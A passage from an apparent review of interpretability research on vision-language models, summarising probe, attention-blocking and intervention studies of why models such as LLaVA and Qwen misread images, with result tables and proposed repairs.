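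The table at the start would place this error in the encoder, but the encoder must have preserved the arrow's direction, perhaps spread over several patches, because probes could read it from the language model's text tokens once the question had named the two nodes. An arrow's direction depends on both of its ends, so a linear probe on one patch may be the wrong tool, just as a linear probe can't tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signals are present and the model fails to use them. For paths between nodes, even probes on the text tokens did only slightly better than chance, so the encoder may have lost that information.

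Their interventions couldn't settle the question. Replacing the most informative patches in encoder layer 27 with an average vector lowered accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points more than replacing random patches. For arrow direction, it made almost no difference, but accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found better evidence of a loss before the language model. LLaVA-OneVision uses the encoder SigLIP and continues to train it together with the language model. The researchers compared the original encoder with the retrained one, measured after the projector, and with the best image vectors inside the language model. These were the value vectors that text tokens read through attention. Higher scores are better on all six tasks:

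| Task | Original SigLIP | Retrained encoder and projector | Best vectors in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating objects from background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Finding a shared object in several images | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Segmenting named classes | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Segmenting a described object | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching points between images | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
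| Following objects through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The original encoder does better than the retrained version on every task. Some spatial detail evidently became harder to read in either the retrained encoder or the projector, but the comparison doesn't show which. The choice of encoder layer also matters, because an encoder can hold useful detail in a layer whose output the projector never receives.

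### How the language model makes up for weak features

The values in the last column of the table are higher than those in the middle one in every row, although the language model gets no further information about the image. It must be rearranging the information it receives so that simple methods can extract it more easily. The comparison favours the language model somewhat, because Liu and colleagues report its best result over all layers and attention heads. Segmentation improved up to layers 14 and 15 and then worsened sharply.

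In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this ability by deliberately damaging the encoder. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. Identifying a part often requires seeing the rest of the body, so they stopped the patches showing the part from attending to the rest of the image, either in the CLIP encoder, in the language model, or in both.

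To measure the result, they applied the language model's output vocabulary directly to the image vectors at each layer. If the correct word is at position $k$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ words, the score is

$$r = 1-\frac{\log k}{\log |V|}$$

A word ranked 10th out of 32,000 scores 0.78, and one ranked 1,000th scores 0.33. For each part, the researchers used the highest score among its patches.

Blocking attention in the language model alone barely lowered the scores, so the language model normally uses parts that the encoder has already identified. Blocking attention in both the encoder and the language model lowered the scores sharply. When attention was blocked only in the encoder, the largest model, LLaVA 13B, recovered most of the loss by combining the patches in its language model. Smaller models recovered less.

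When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, LLaVA 13B recovered almost completely. Blocking the last 18 was about as harmful as blocking all 24. They conclude that the first six layers extract visual features that the language model can't replace. But leaving only those six intact barely helped, so the results point more to the exchange between patches in layers 7 to 18.

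A weakness in the encoder therefore doesn't necessarily cause an error, and the same encoder may look adequate with a large language model and poor with a small one. But the experiment measured whether the right word could be read from the image vectors, not whether the models answered questions correctly.

### Failing to see or failing to know

Some wrong answers have little to do with vision. A model may recognise a moth but not know where the species lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a decision tree to separate such cases from failures of vision. They used almost 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, and removed every question that any of their four VLMs could answer without the image.

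1. They ask the VLM whether the image shows the correct entity, and ask again with three wrong names. The VLM recognises the entity only if it gets all four answers right. Otherwise the label is "unknown entity".
2. They gradually degrade images that the VLM recognises. If recognition fails at some point, they label the degraded image "visual-evidence failure".
3. If the VLM recognises the entity and answers the original question correctly, the label is "success".
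4. If the answer is wrong, they put the name into the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" If the VLM now succeeds, the label is "unrecallable fact", and otherwise "unknown fact".

Unknown facts were usually the largest group, making up 51 to 64% of the questions about plants and animals and about 37% of the others. The recognition test is itself a question that passes through all three parts of the model, so "failing to see" in this scheme doesn't imply a fault in the encoder.

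Vo and colleagues then trained a probe for each decision, to predict the label before the VLM begins its answer. The features are activations from later layers of the language model, either at the last image token or at the last eight tokens of the prompt. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four VLMs:

| Decision | Best features | Score | Random |
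|---|---|---|---|
| Does the VLM recognise the entity? | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the image degraded or the entity unknown? | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will the answer be correct? | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Would naming the entity help? | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe that scored 97.0 could have succeeded just by detecting image damage, because one group consists of artificially degraded images and the other of undamaged ones. In the last row, where the task is to separate missing knowledge from failed recall, the probes perform barely above chance.

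Multiplying the probabilities along each branch predicts how likely each outcome is. Suppose the probabilities estimated from the probes are 0.8 for recognition, 0.3 for a correct answer after recognition, and 0.4 for success after naming the entity. The probability of an unknown fact is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34, compared with 0.24 for success.

The prediction determines which repair to try. GPT-5 restores a degraded image, identifies an unknown entity, rewrites the question to include a name the VLM supplied, or provides facts relevant to the question. The VLM then answers again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL on plants and animals.

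In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts, which may include the answer. The researchers only compare accuracy before and after the repairs, so they don't show whether choosing a repair for each question works better than giving every question the same facts. The result is good evidence that outside knowledge helps, but much weaker evidence that the diagnoses are right.

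### Attention or MLPs inside the language model?

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, looked for the components behind different kinds of error. They used questions from GQA, which come with a list of the steps needed to answer them, such as selecting an object, relating it to another or naming its colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they intervened at each layer of the language model in three ways:

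- They replaced the image tokens of the relevant object with the average image token.
- They stopped the answer token from attending to the object.
- They set the MLP's output at the answer token to zero.

For each question, they recorded the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ over all layers:

$$D = \max_\ell\big[\log p(a) - \log p_\ell(a)\big]$$

The table compares $D$ between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The figures are differences measured in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), and a negative figure means a larger drop for the questions it got wrong. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

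| Operation | Accuracy (%) | Object replaced | Attention blocked | MLP output removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4 | +0.75* | −0.19 | −0.80* |
| Relate objects | 44.8 | −0.17* | −0.32* | −0.17* |
| Verify a property or relation | 86.4 | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.71* |
| Name an attribute | 67.4 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.33* |

Gupta and colleagues therefore associate errors in selecting objects and extracting attributes with the MLPs, and errors in multi-step relations with attention in layers 28 to 35. They interpret the relation errors as the result of the model repeatedly returning to the object instead of computing the relation.

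The direction of the effect doesn't fit this explanation well. On the relation questions that the model got wrong, blocking attention to the object made the correct answer less likely by 0.298, compared with 0.164 on the questions it got right, so the attention was supporting the correct answer. The MLPs also supported the correct answer on the selection questions that the model got wrong. These components matter more on some failed questions, but showing that they cause the failures would require an intervention that turns wrong answers into right ones.

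The division between attention and MLPs also depends on the task and the model. On a second dataset, VSR, where each question requires only one spatial judgement, the errors were associated mainly with the MLPs at the object's own tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effects for naming attributes persisted, but those for selecting and relating objects disappeared. In the same Qwen model that Gupta and colleagues studied, the number of an ostrich's legs reached the answer through attention in one layer, with no contribution from that layer's MLP. Gupta and colleagues describe their method as diagnostic and didn't attempt a repair.

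### Repairs that followed from the diagnoses

Supplying coordinates works only for questions about a few points. When Tartaglini and colleagues gave the models true coordinates for plots with 16 to 128 points and asked about correlations, clusters or outliers, accuracy fell. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples helped more generally, raising average accuracy from 54.2% to 77.7% for Llama, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. Because errors remained, a lack of practice with charts is unlikely to have been the only problem.

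Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of normal and edited images, and accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced one group of language-model layers at a time in the original model with the fine-tuned versions. Replacing only the middle layers gave an accuracy of 24.3%, and replacing the final 14 to 20 layers gave the largest gain. Changes to the language model were enough to produce the whole improvement, which supports the view that the vision encoder was already supplying much of the information the language model needed.

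Liu and colleagues improved LLaVA-OneVision without further training. They found that some of its key vectors for image tokens are nearly the same for every image, much like the artefact patches in ViTs. Stopping text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers of the language model raised the POPE score from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in the early layers made the model considerably worse.

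Better use of the image vectors could bring a much larger gain. LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered 53.8% of questions about which of two pictures matches the art style of a third. Comparing its internal image vectors directly gave the right answer on a further 33.3%, but nobody has yet turned that comparison into a general fix.
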